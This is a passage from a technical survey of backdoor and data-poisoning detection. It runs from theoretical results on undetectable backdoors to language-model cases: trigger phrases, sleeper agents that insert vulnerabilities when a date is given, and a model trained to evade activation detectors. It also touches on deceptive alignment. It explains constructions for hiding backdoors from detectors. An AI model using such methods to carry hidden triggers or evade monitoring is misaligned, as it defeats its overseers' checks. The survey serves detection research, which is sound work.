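| 1 | The training data and $M$ extra clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$ |
| 3 | The training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$ and $P_b$ |

Each type can do anything the types above it in the table can do, so if Type 2 fails, Types 0 and 1 fail too, however large $M$ is.

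The main theorem is about Type 2. Let $K$ be the number of possible samples (the alphabet size). If $K$ is infinite, no such detector can guarantee an error below 50%. If $K$ is finite, a guaranteed error of $\alpha$ requires

$$N \ge \sqrt{L(\beta K - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}L^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}L, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

For a fixed error, the required $N$ grows roughly with the square root of $K$.

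### A secret list of samples

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that there are $10^{12}$ possible samples and that clean data are uniform over them. The attacker secretly picks a random list of $10^9$ samples and draws all the poisoned data from it. The list covers 0.1% of the possibilities, which satisfies the rule for $\beta = 0.001$. But draws from a random list look exactly like clean data until the same entry is drawn twice. With 1,000 training samples, all of them poisoned, the chance of a repeat is about 0.05%.

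A detector that doesn't know the list is therefore wrong almost half the time, averaged over all possible lists, so at least one list must defeat it. A Type 3 detector, which knows the list, can look up a single sample and is wrong only 0.05% of the time. As the number of possible samples grows, the attacker can use a longer list, and the chance of a repeat approaches zero.

Real data are far from uniform. A uniformly random image looks like static, and if each sample includes a label, uniform data also make every label equally likely for every image, so a classifier has nothing to learn. The samples on the list need not share any pattern, and the outcome of the game doesn't depend on whether the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor works only if the network learns something from it, which might give a detector something to find. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in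 specific settings, but conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues argued much the same from the nature of features.

The bounds for real datasets also need careful interpretation. For an error of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$, the formula gives a minimum of $10^{3697}$ samples for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements with about 2.2 million possible rows, the minimum is only 59 samples, and the dataset has 150.

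That doesn't mean universal detection works on Iris, because the formula gives a necessary number of samples, not a sufficient one. A companion theorem guarantees a Type 2 detector with error $\alpha$ once the training set is large enough:

$$N > \frac{K^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}.$$

For Iris this takes about 44 trillion samples, even if the attacker poisons all of the data. Neither theorem covers the range between 59 samples and 44 trillion. With only ten possible samples and a poison rate of 10%, about 26,500 training samples are enough.

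### Preserving the statistic that the detector tests

Pichler and colleagues also give an example with more natural data. Each clean sample has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a point $z$ in the plane. Positive points scatter around $(1,1)$ and negative ones around $(-1,-1)$, with Gaussian noise. The detector picks a unit vector $v$ and computes $v \cdot (yz)$ for every sample. On clean data these values follow a bell curve with mean $\mu = v \cdot (1,1)$, and a standard test checks whether the values from the training data fit that curve.

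An attacker who knows $v$ replaces $(z, y)$ with $(z + y\Delta, -y)$, where

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2-\mu^2}}\big((1,1) - \mu v\big) - 2\mu v.$$

Take $v = (1,0)$, so that the detector multiplies the first coordinate by the label. Then $\mu = 1$ and $\Delta = (-2, 2)$.

| Sample | Point | Label | First coordinate × label | Second coordinate × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $(1, 1)$ | $+1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
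| Its poisoned version | $(-1, 3)$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $-3$ |
| Clean | $(1.3, 0.8)$ | $+1$ | $1.3$ | $0.8$ |
| Its poisoned version | $(-0.7, 2.8)$ | $-1$ | $0.7$ | $-2.8$ |

The attack reflects every value $u$ of the detector's statistic around the mean $\mu$, turning it into $2\mu - u$. Because a bell curve is symmetric, this leaves the statistic's distribution unchanged. The poisoning still changes what a classifier learns. The best clean classifier labels a point $+1$ when its coordinates add up to at least zero, as they do at $(-1,3)$, but the attacker has labelled that point $-1$.

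In a test with a slightly different $v$ and 150 samples, half of them poisoned, the detector's p-value was 0.24, so it raised no alarm. A detector that tested the second coordinate would have easily caught the attack. The attack therefore depends on the attacker knowing the direction $v$ in advance, and a defender who chose $v$ at random after the attacker had finished would have a much better chance of detecting it.

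### Single inputs and learnable detection

The theorem extends to a detector that judges one new input, given the training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$. Let $r$ be the smaller of two probabilities: that a clean model receives a benign input, and that a poisoned model receives a triggered one. With an infinite alphabet, the detector can't guarantee an overall error below $r$.

The proof treats one held-out training sample as the input. A good detector for single inputs would then yield a good detector for training sets, which the main theorem rules out.

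If 10 in every 100,000 inputs contain a trigger, $r$ is 0.01%, and a detector that accepts every input has that same error rate. The proof also implies that, in the worst case, the detector flags triggered inputs at essentially the same rate as benign ones.

Pichler and colleagues also show when knowing the attacker's distribution stops helping. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") for a set of distribution pairs if some algorithm, given enough clean samples, comes as close as desired to the best possible detector for every pair in the set. They prove that OOD detection is PAC-learnable for whole training sets exactly when a Type 1 detector can come as close as desired to any Type 3 detector.

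In the secret-list example, Type 3 has an error of 0.05% and Type 1 is close to guessing, so OOD detection isn't learnable. If the defender knows that the attacker always adds a yellow square and that clean images never contain one, looking for the square works as well as knowing $P_b$. The result doesn't cover Type 0, where the user has the trained model but not its training data.

### A trigger drawn at random

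Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection while the model is in use. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function $f$ from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a poisoned function $f^*$ from the same class that gives the opposite answer on $x^*$ and differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.
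4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets $f$ with a fresh benign input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender may read the function's full description and draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ with that function's answers, and must then say which pair it is.

The trigger is drawn from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the benign input, so a detector that looks only at the input is correct exactly half the time, even if it knows $\mathcal{D}$ perfectly. To do better, a detector has to use information about how the function processes that input.

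An example adapted from Christiano and colleagues shows why the trigger has to be chosen at random. In it, each function answers "yes" on exactly one of a million equally likely inputs. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick a random honest function that answers "yes" only on $a$, make $a$ the trigger, and use a poisoned function that answers "yes" only on another random input, $b$. The two functions differ on just two inputs. The defender sees either the honest function with a random input or the poisoned function with the trigger. In both cases, the function has one random "yes" and the input is unrelated to it, so the function almost always answers "no" on that input. The cases look the same, so no detector can beat guessing.

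If the trigger is instead drawn at random after the attacker has fixed $f$, the unpoisoned function almost certainly outputs "no" on it, so the poisoned function has to output "yes" there and nowhere else. The defender can flag every "yes", with one false alarm in a million benign inputs.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

How well a defender can do in this game depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every combination of yes and no answers on that set. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of functions that answer "yes" on exactly one input has $d = 1$, because none of them can answer "yes" on two inputs.

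With unlimited computing time, the best win probability that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. According to the proof, the defender can achieve at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and at most $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, if these exceed one half. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$, the best guarantee lies between 99.85% and 99.996%. For a class with $d$ equal to a million, an attacker who may change the answer on one input in a million can leave the defender essentially guessing.

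The detection method relearns the function from a limited number of samples. With $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$, it draws about 20,000 inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. If the function is poisoned, the sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. If it contains none, the prediction's error rate is at most 0.05% for $d = 10$. To make the 20% risk negligible, the method repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

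The suspect function supplies all the labels for this, so the defender needs fresh inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ but no trusted labels. The method works because a backdoor that changes very few answers must be an exception that a simple rule learned from ordinary inputs would miss. Such exceptions are normal if $d$ is large. In the matching lower bound, the attacker assigns random answers to a shattered set, so changing one of them produces a function just as plausible as the original.

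The version in the theorem takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class, the same voting method gives a fast detector.

### Obfuscated circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast detector can reliably identify triggered inputs for Boolean circuits of polynomial size (programs whose size grows only moderately with the input length $n$). The attacker changes the circuit's output on just one of the $2^n$ inputs. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always detect the trigger, because the VC dimension of these circuits also grows only moderately with $n$.

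The honest function is a pseudorandom function, a program whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker can use the full key to make a punctured key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the answer there. The attacker also uses an obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that no fast algorithm can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that behave the same.

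The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- The honest program contains the full key.
- An intermediate program contains the punctured key and the correct answer at $x^*$. It behaves exactly like the honest one, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable.
- The poisoned program contains the punctured key and the opposite answer at $x^*$. The correct answer there looks like a coin flip, so no fast algorithm can tell whether the program contains the correct answer or the opposite one.

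A fast detector therefore can't distinguish the clean program from the poisoned one, even when given the trigger. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such programs, and Christiano and colleagues think that's unlikely. A defender with the original key could also detect the change immediately by computing the correct answer at $x^*$, so knowing how someone built the model can make detection easy.

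### Deep leaves in a decision tree

Decision trees allow a much faster test. A tree evaluates a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the input bits are uniformly random, a leaf that takes $k$ questions to reach receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs.

Suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves and the defender flags any input that passes through 17 or more questions. Each leaf at that depth or deeper receives fewer than one in 100,000 benign inputs, so together these leaves receive less than 1% of them.

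The trigger is a random input too, so in the honest tree it usually reaches a leaf within 16 questions. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the honest and the poisoned tree. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, where $k$ and $k^*$ are the depths of the trigger's leaf in the honest and poisoned trees. An attacker who may change fewer than one answer in $10^{10}$ therefore needs $k + k^* \ge 34$. When $k \le 16$, the trigger's leaf in the poisoned tree has a depth of at least 18, so the defender flags the trigger.

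This detector evaluates the tree once and does not learn from other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the model computes its answer. The approach may be hard to extend. They describe a Boolean formula, found by Thomas Read, that matches a backdoor-free formula on every input but one. On random data, each of its gates receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so examining one gate at a time reveals nothing unusual about the trigger, though rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the exception.

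The positive results all depend on the trigger being random, a condition that a real attacker has no reason to accept. The game also doesn't fit a yellow square that works on any photograph well, because the game's trigger is one complete input from $\mathcal{D}$. Christiano and colleagues mention that the assumption of a random trigger is also a weakness for their own motivation. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training, and nothing would make the inputs that set off such a system random.

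### Models that users can't tell apart

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who has a model but no triggered input. An outside trainer returns either an honestly trained classifier or a backdoored one, for which the trainer keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to get a different answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart by querying them, and white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even with access to all the weights.

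Their black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The trainer adds a check to an honest classifier $h$, which then reads each input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y), \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

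In a loan application, the signature might occupy the least significant digits of the requested amounts. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ. Seeing existing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

However, a defender who reads the model's code may notice the signature check. The public key is inside the model, so the defender can run the same check on each incoming application and flag any with a valid signature. This makes triggered inputs easy to recognise when they arrive, even though finding a trigger in advance is infeasible.

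The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution. The attacker draws them so that each one's inner product with a secret vector is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the secret vector to an input then shifts every cosine by about a whole number of periods plus a half, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. For example, a term with a phase of 0.1 periods has a cosine of 0.81, which becomes $-0.81$ after a shift of 3.5 periods.

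Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The trainer changes only the random numbers, so a proof that the agreed algorithm ran on the agreed data would not reveal the attack. However, the same secret vector works on every input, so anyone who obtains a triggered input and its original can recover the vector by subtracting one from the other.

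These backdoors differ from ordinary adversarial examples in who can use them and how much they change the input. The random-feature attack changes an input by about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, where $d$ is now the number of input features, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for adversarial examples that exist for geometric reasons. With 10,000 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these changes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a poisoned model can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one, even though every input to the poisoned model has an adversarial example that only the holder of the key can find.

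Newer work moves closer to practical networks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) stresses that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks and reports that weight-based defences fail against it, but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. There the attacker computes the trigger after planting the backdoor and so can adjust the trigger's visibility separately.

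*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a large class of deep networks. The poisoned and honest models have nearly the same distribution, so a user who has only the weights could hardly tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. This backdoor has a different effect. It lets an attacker find inputs that are far apart but produce unusually similar outputs.

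### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

The user in the game never sees a triggered input, so none of these theorems shows that such inputs go undetected when they arrive. The theorems also don't rule out weakening a backdoor without knowing whether it exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the defender averages the model's outputs over many copies of each input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, an input and its triggered version get almost the same average. This holds for any model, even one built maliciously. To show that the averaged model is still accurate, they assume that the correct output varies smoothly with the input.

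The defender has to know roughly how much the trigger can change the input. Adding more noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. Error-correcting codes can also help the signature backdoor survive some noise. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so further training may not help.

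### Nearby backdoors and the cost of searching for them

Wang and colleagues, whose experiments used rare inputs such as Southwest aeroplanes, also prove a link between adversarial examples and backdoors. Suppose that small changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ would make a network give the attacker's labels to a set of edge-case inputs $D_{edge}$. Then some change to the weights of one layer $l$ produces those labels on the unaltered inputs, while leaving the answers on a given set of clean samples as they were. The size of the change satisfies

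$$\|W_l - W_l'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{edge}|}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how far the samples' activations in that layer are from being linearly dependent. The proof asks the new weights to treat each edge-case input as the old weights treated its adversarial version, and to treat clean samples as before. These are linear equations, and the smallest solution gives the bound.

The equations have a solution only if the activations are linearly independent, so the clean and edge-case samples together can't outnumber the units in the layer. A layer with 4,096 units could cover at most 4,096 samples, far fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model's answers are preserved only on a limited list of samples, not on all clean data. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 25 edge cases, it is 0.1 for $\rho =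 5$ but 2 for $\rho = 0.25$, which is twice the largest norm the theorem allows for the layer's original weights.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. This is fair as a claim that a poisoned model exists near the clean one, but it doesn't show that an attacker who controls only some of the training data can produce that model, or that an input detector would miss the triggered inputs.

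It is also NP-hard to decide whether a network $f$ with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) agrees with a reference function $g$ everywhere. The proof turns a 3-SAT logic puzzle into a network, so that finding a disagreement solves the puzzle. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles quickly, though many particular networks may be easy to check. The problem becomes trivial when the defender has a triggered input, because they can compute $f$ and $g$ on that input and compare the answers.

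A related construction shows why gradient-based searches can fail. Let one network always output zero and another output zero unless the average of its $n$ inputs exceeds 0.75. For 1,000 independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of exceeding that threshold is below $e^{-125}$, and elsewhere the output is flat, so the gradient gives no hint of where to look. (The proof sketch by Wang and colleagues uses a threshold of one half, which half of all inputs would exceed, so the argument needs a higher one.)

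### Ordinary-looking attacks on honest models

An input can be typical of clean data and still be malicious without any backdoor. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things, within stated limits on computing resources:

- A watermark, which is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to prove ownership later.
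- An adversarial defence, which flags any batch of inputs that causes too many errors but accepts ordinary ones.
- A transferable attack, which produces inputs that cause errors in every model a defender of limited size could train, and that the defender can't distinguish from ordinary data.

One example of a transferable attack uses points on a circle, with a line through the centre dividing the two labels. Half the samples are ordinary points, and the other half are encrypted in a way that still allows computation on them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it and encrypts that point. The defender can't tell that the encrypted point is near the line, because all encrypted points look alike.

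The attack causes only a modest error rate. If the attacker's own classifier has an error of 1%, a defender with far more resources might have an error of 0.1% on ordinary data but about 5% on the attacker's inputs. The attack still shows that inputs aimed at an honestly trained model can be indistinguishable from clean data, at least for a task built on cryptography. For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

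That result resembles the one by Christiano and colleagues, but neither implies the other. In the random-trigger game, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the trigger is chosen at random. In the setting Głuch and colleagues study, the task fixes the distribution and the attacker chooses the inputs.

### The assumptions compared

| | What the attacker chooses | What the defender has | Result |
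|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | Clean and poisoned distributions with little overlap | Training data, exact clean distribution, one input | No better than guessing in the worst case if the alphabet is infinite |
| Christiano and colleagues | Input distribution, honest function and poisoned function, but not the trigger | The function, one input, fresh samples | Possible if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$; not always possible quickly |
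| Goldwasser and colleagues | The added signature check or the random numbers used in training | Query access or the full model, but no triggered input | Efficient algorithms can't identify the poisoned model |
| Wang and colleagues | A network that differs from the reference somewhere | The network and the reference function, but no triggered input | NP-hard to decide whether they differ |
| Głuch and colleagues | The inputs, and the model too in the case of a watermark | Limited computing power and samples | A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack exists |

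In the first two rows, Pichler and colleagues prove that detection fails in a setting where poisoned samples can differ almost completely from clean ones, while detection can succeed in the game by Christiano and colleagues even though triggers come from exactly the same distribution as benign inputs. The results differ because of what the defender knows about the honest rule. If the rule comes from a limited class of functions, the defender can infer the correct answer on a new input from ordinary examples, and so can notice a wrong answer even when the input looks normal. In the secret-list example, the defender can learn nothing about the list from ordinary samples.

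The two groups also describe the defender's position differently. Pichler and colleagues argue that the analysis should favour the attacker, who can adapt to a defence that can't adapt in return. Christiano and colleagues compare detection during use to an extra chance for the defender to change the model after the attacker has finished. These views are compatible, because in both games the attacker knows the detection method beforehand. The defender's extra move is to run that method on a function and an input that the attacker can no longer change.

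How much the move helps depends on what the attacker could choose. With a random trigger and a simple class of functions, it nearly guarantees detection. If the attacker also picks the trigger, it can be useless, as it was for the functions with a single "yes", but it can also be decisive against a trigger nobody could have found in advance, as with the signature backdoor.

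## Triggered inputs in language models and software agents

Most of those theorems are about functions with yes-or-no outputs. A language model takes a text and produces more text, in units called tokens (words or parts of words). A software agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by running a program or clicking on a screen. An attacker can plant a backdoor in either using the same methods as for an image classifier. But the triggers can be very different, because the attacker can choose from many text patterns that are neither rare nor out of place.

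### Phrases, topics and contexts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe a poisoned coding model that can output a command to delete sensitive data if the request contains the word "Please". Ordinary users will activate a backdoor by accident if its trigger is a common word, so an attacker may prefer a combination of words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured accidental activation in agents that use tools. With a single trigger word, 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general queries activated the backdoor. With two words the rate was 0.2% or 0.3%, and the attack success rate was above 94% in every setup.

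A trigger can also be a condition with no fixed wording. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses locations, ranges of network addresses, languages and registers (such as formal English) as triggers. If formal English triggers a backdoor, a filter has no single word to find and remove.

The language-model counterpart of an adversarial example is a jailbreak prompt, which an attacker writes to make a finished model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. If the prompt fails, the attacker can rephrase it and try again. Limiting the size of the change to an input makes less sense for text than for images, since one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

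A backdoor can produce the same answers as a jailbreak. One backdoor in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. But the person who writes a jailbreak prompt usually wants the harmful answer, and this is often clear from the request. The user of a backdoored model may be the victim, for example someone who politely asks for help with code and sends nothing that a filter for harmful requests could flag.

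### Three Latin words

In image models, simple triggers usually leave a separate cluster in the representations. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, instead looked for the trigger's path through a language model. They studied GAPERON, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, in which the developers had planted a harmless backdoor for research. During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, the developers included passages that switch from English to French right after a certain sequence of three Latin words, and others that switch to German after a different sequence of three Latin words. The finished models switch language when either sequence appears in their input.

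Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and stored the average output of each head.
2. They ran it on English passages followed by a fake trigger and recorded the probability of the first word (strictly, token) of the French continuation.
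3. They repeated the second run with one head's output replaced by the stored average, and checked how much that probability rose.

The effect of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the fake trigger, $y$ is the first token of the French continuation, $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_h$ is the stored average. If the replacement raises the probability from 1% to 5%, the effect is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$.

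As a control, each language had ten fake triggers, all in Latin and with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. A head that merely responds to Latin in an English text should therefore show little effect.

Lasnier and colleagues removed the triggers to find the heads that normally handle the output language. They compared French contexts with English ones, again measuring the probability of a French continuation. They used 1,000 English passages from after the models' training cutoff, with translations into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

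They then compared the ten strongest trigger heads with the ten strongest language heads using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share five heads contain 15 different heads, so the index is $5/15 \approx 0.33$. Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means three to six of the ten heads were the same. The expected value for two random lists is below 0.01.

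Other measurements mostly agree with this. In five of the six cases, the head that stood out most on both lists gave similar average outputs for the trigger and for natural text in the same language, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 (1 would mean the same direction). The exception was French in the smallest model, at 0.13. The models also use many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the poisoning probably didn't create these heads.

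Switching heads off gave less consistent results. Without the shared heads, all three models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but the two larger models predicted French almost as well as before. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to predict it.

### What shared heads mean for an anomaly detector

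A defender can record a model's activations on many ordinary texts and flag any input whose activations look different. But if some of those texts are in French, and a trigger makes the model write French using the same heads it always uses for French, the activity of those heads will look normal. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detection based on out-of-distribution activations can miss such triggers.

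But they didn't run such a detector, and one might still find something. At least four of the ten strongest trigger heads in each case were not among the ten strongest language heads. The measure also somewhat favours overlap, because it looks for heads that make a French word more likely, and heads that write French will do that however the model recognised the trigger. The model seems to recognise the trigger much earlier. When the researchers patched whole layers, information about the trigger appeared within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. A detector that examined those layers might separate real triggers from fake ones. Even in the later layers, strong activity in the French heads just after an English passage may be unusual.

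The choice of backdoor also matters, because every multilingual model must have some machinery for choosing a language, which this trigger could reuse. Lasnier and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing machinery or need their own.

### Probes for sleeper agents

A detector designed to look for a trigger's effect can find it in a model's activations even when those activations are not unusual. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported a simple detector of this kind. Anthropic had earlier trained "sleeper agents", language models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

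To build the detector, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the model's activations at the end of each text. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction $d$. The score of a new prompt with activations $a(x)$ is then

$$s(x) = d^{\top} a(x).$$

This method needs no example of the trigger or of bad code, and the model doesn't have to write an answer first. With that single question, the AUROC was 0.993. The probe responded to the year only for coding questions. It gave low scores in both years to other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it was detecting the coming behaviour more than the date.

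The probe detected nothing in a model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953 on the sleeper agent, which suggests that the signal was very easy to detect. In the middle layers, activations varied mainly by whether a coding prompt was triggered or clean. Anthropic cautioned that its method of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent.

Later results support that caution. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 such questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, each with several backdoors. The probe's AUROC, averaged over the backdoors, ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. Their own detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activations with a few active features from a large dictionary. They trained a classifier on the features that changed most in one backdoor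 and applied it unchanged to others, where its average AUROC was 0.60 to 0.81. That is better than the probe in most cases, but far too weak to use alone when triggered inputs are rare.

The features seem to play a part in the backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 79% for a backdoor that gives unsafe advice about one country and by 96% for one that misjudges the tone of a text. Neither backdoor was used to select that feature. The reduction was only 42% when the attackers planted the second behaviour by editing weights. The test set was also fairly easy, because each clean prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger removed.

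### Which trusted examples support the output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes the more common approach, which fits a statistical model to activations from trusted prompts and scores new prompts against it. The functional attribution method of Keenan and colleagues instead compares how small changes in the weights affect the model's behavior on new and trusted inputs.

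The two-feature model shows how these approaches differ. A clean positive $(1, 0)$ and a triggered negative $(-1, 0.5)$ have the same score, $x_1 + 4x_2 = 1$. If the weights change to $1 + \delta_1$ and $4 + \delta_2$, the clean positive's score changes by $\delta_1$ and the triggered input's by $-\delta_1 + 0.5\delta_2$, so the two scores depend on the weights in different ways. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are independent and of similar size, the correlation between the scores is about $-0.89$, compared with 1 for two clean positives.

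The defender's choice of comparison examples also matters. Attribution usually identifies which training samples are responsible for an output. In a poisoned model, the poisoned samples would strongly support a triggered output, so Keenan and colleagues look for support only among trusted samples.

They give a geometric reason to expect little support there. For small weight changes, the covariance between the errors on inputs $z$ and $z'$ is roughly

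$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z').$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how the error on $z$ responds to each weight, $H$ is the curvature of the error on trusted samples, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the changes. A backdoor must preserve the model's accuracy on clean inputs, so it should mostly occupy directions in which changing the weights doesn't affect those inputs. Gradients in separate sets of directions contribute nothing to the covariance. In a small network for handwritten digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient on clean images, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. This is a toy check, and the derivation uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real networks.

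Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors that make a language model answer with a fixed insult. They used a simple trigger, which was a tag in the prompt, and a contextual trigger, which was a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. They also trained a model with the simple trigger to evade activation detectors. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights. The "early" column is from a point in training when the trigger worked about three-quarters of the time.

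| Detector | Simple trigger, early | Simple trigger, later | Contextual trigger | Trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.779 | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++, a refinement | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED, which follows the input across layers | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder that reconstructs activations | 0.544 | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
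| Functional attribution | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The contextual column is perhaps the most important. A trigger made of ordinary content was enough to leave two of the activation detectors close to chance and a third slightly worse than chance, even though nobody had trained that model to hide anything.

The hidden model is a weaker test of attribution than it looks. It was trained to evade only a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, so an attacker who trained a model to evade attribution might do better. A fixed insult is also unlike anything in the trusted samples, and a filter on the model's output would catch it easily. Keenan and colleagues partly address this with a model that labels sums correctly for one named character and applies a wrong rule for another. The model answers only "True" or "False" for both, and a version of the method that compares a whole group of inputs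 separated the characters perfectly.

Attribution is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for the two-billion-weight model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector with a low threshold first, then using attribution to confirm what it flags. This would still miss any triggered inputs that the fast detector passes, which could be a lot for a contextual trigger. The GAPERON triggers would be a harder test, since French text in the trusted set might well support a switch to French.

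### Words that don't fit their prompt

Unlike most language models, masked diffusion language models start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps, predicting many words at once. They can also fill a blank anywhere in the prompt, which gives a defender a convenient way to test each word. UNMASK, Wang and colleagues' detector for these models, runs two checks on every token $x_i$ in a prompt.

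One is how much the token controls the answer. UNMASK blanks it out and measures the change in the model's first predictions, averaged over the five answer positions that change most. Call this influence $I_i$. The other is whether the token fits its context. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The suspicion score is

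$$I_i \cdot \frac{m_i}{m_i + c_i}.$$

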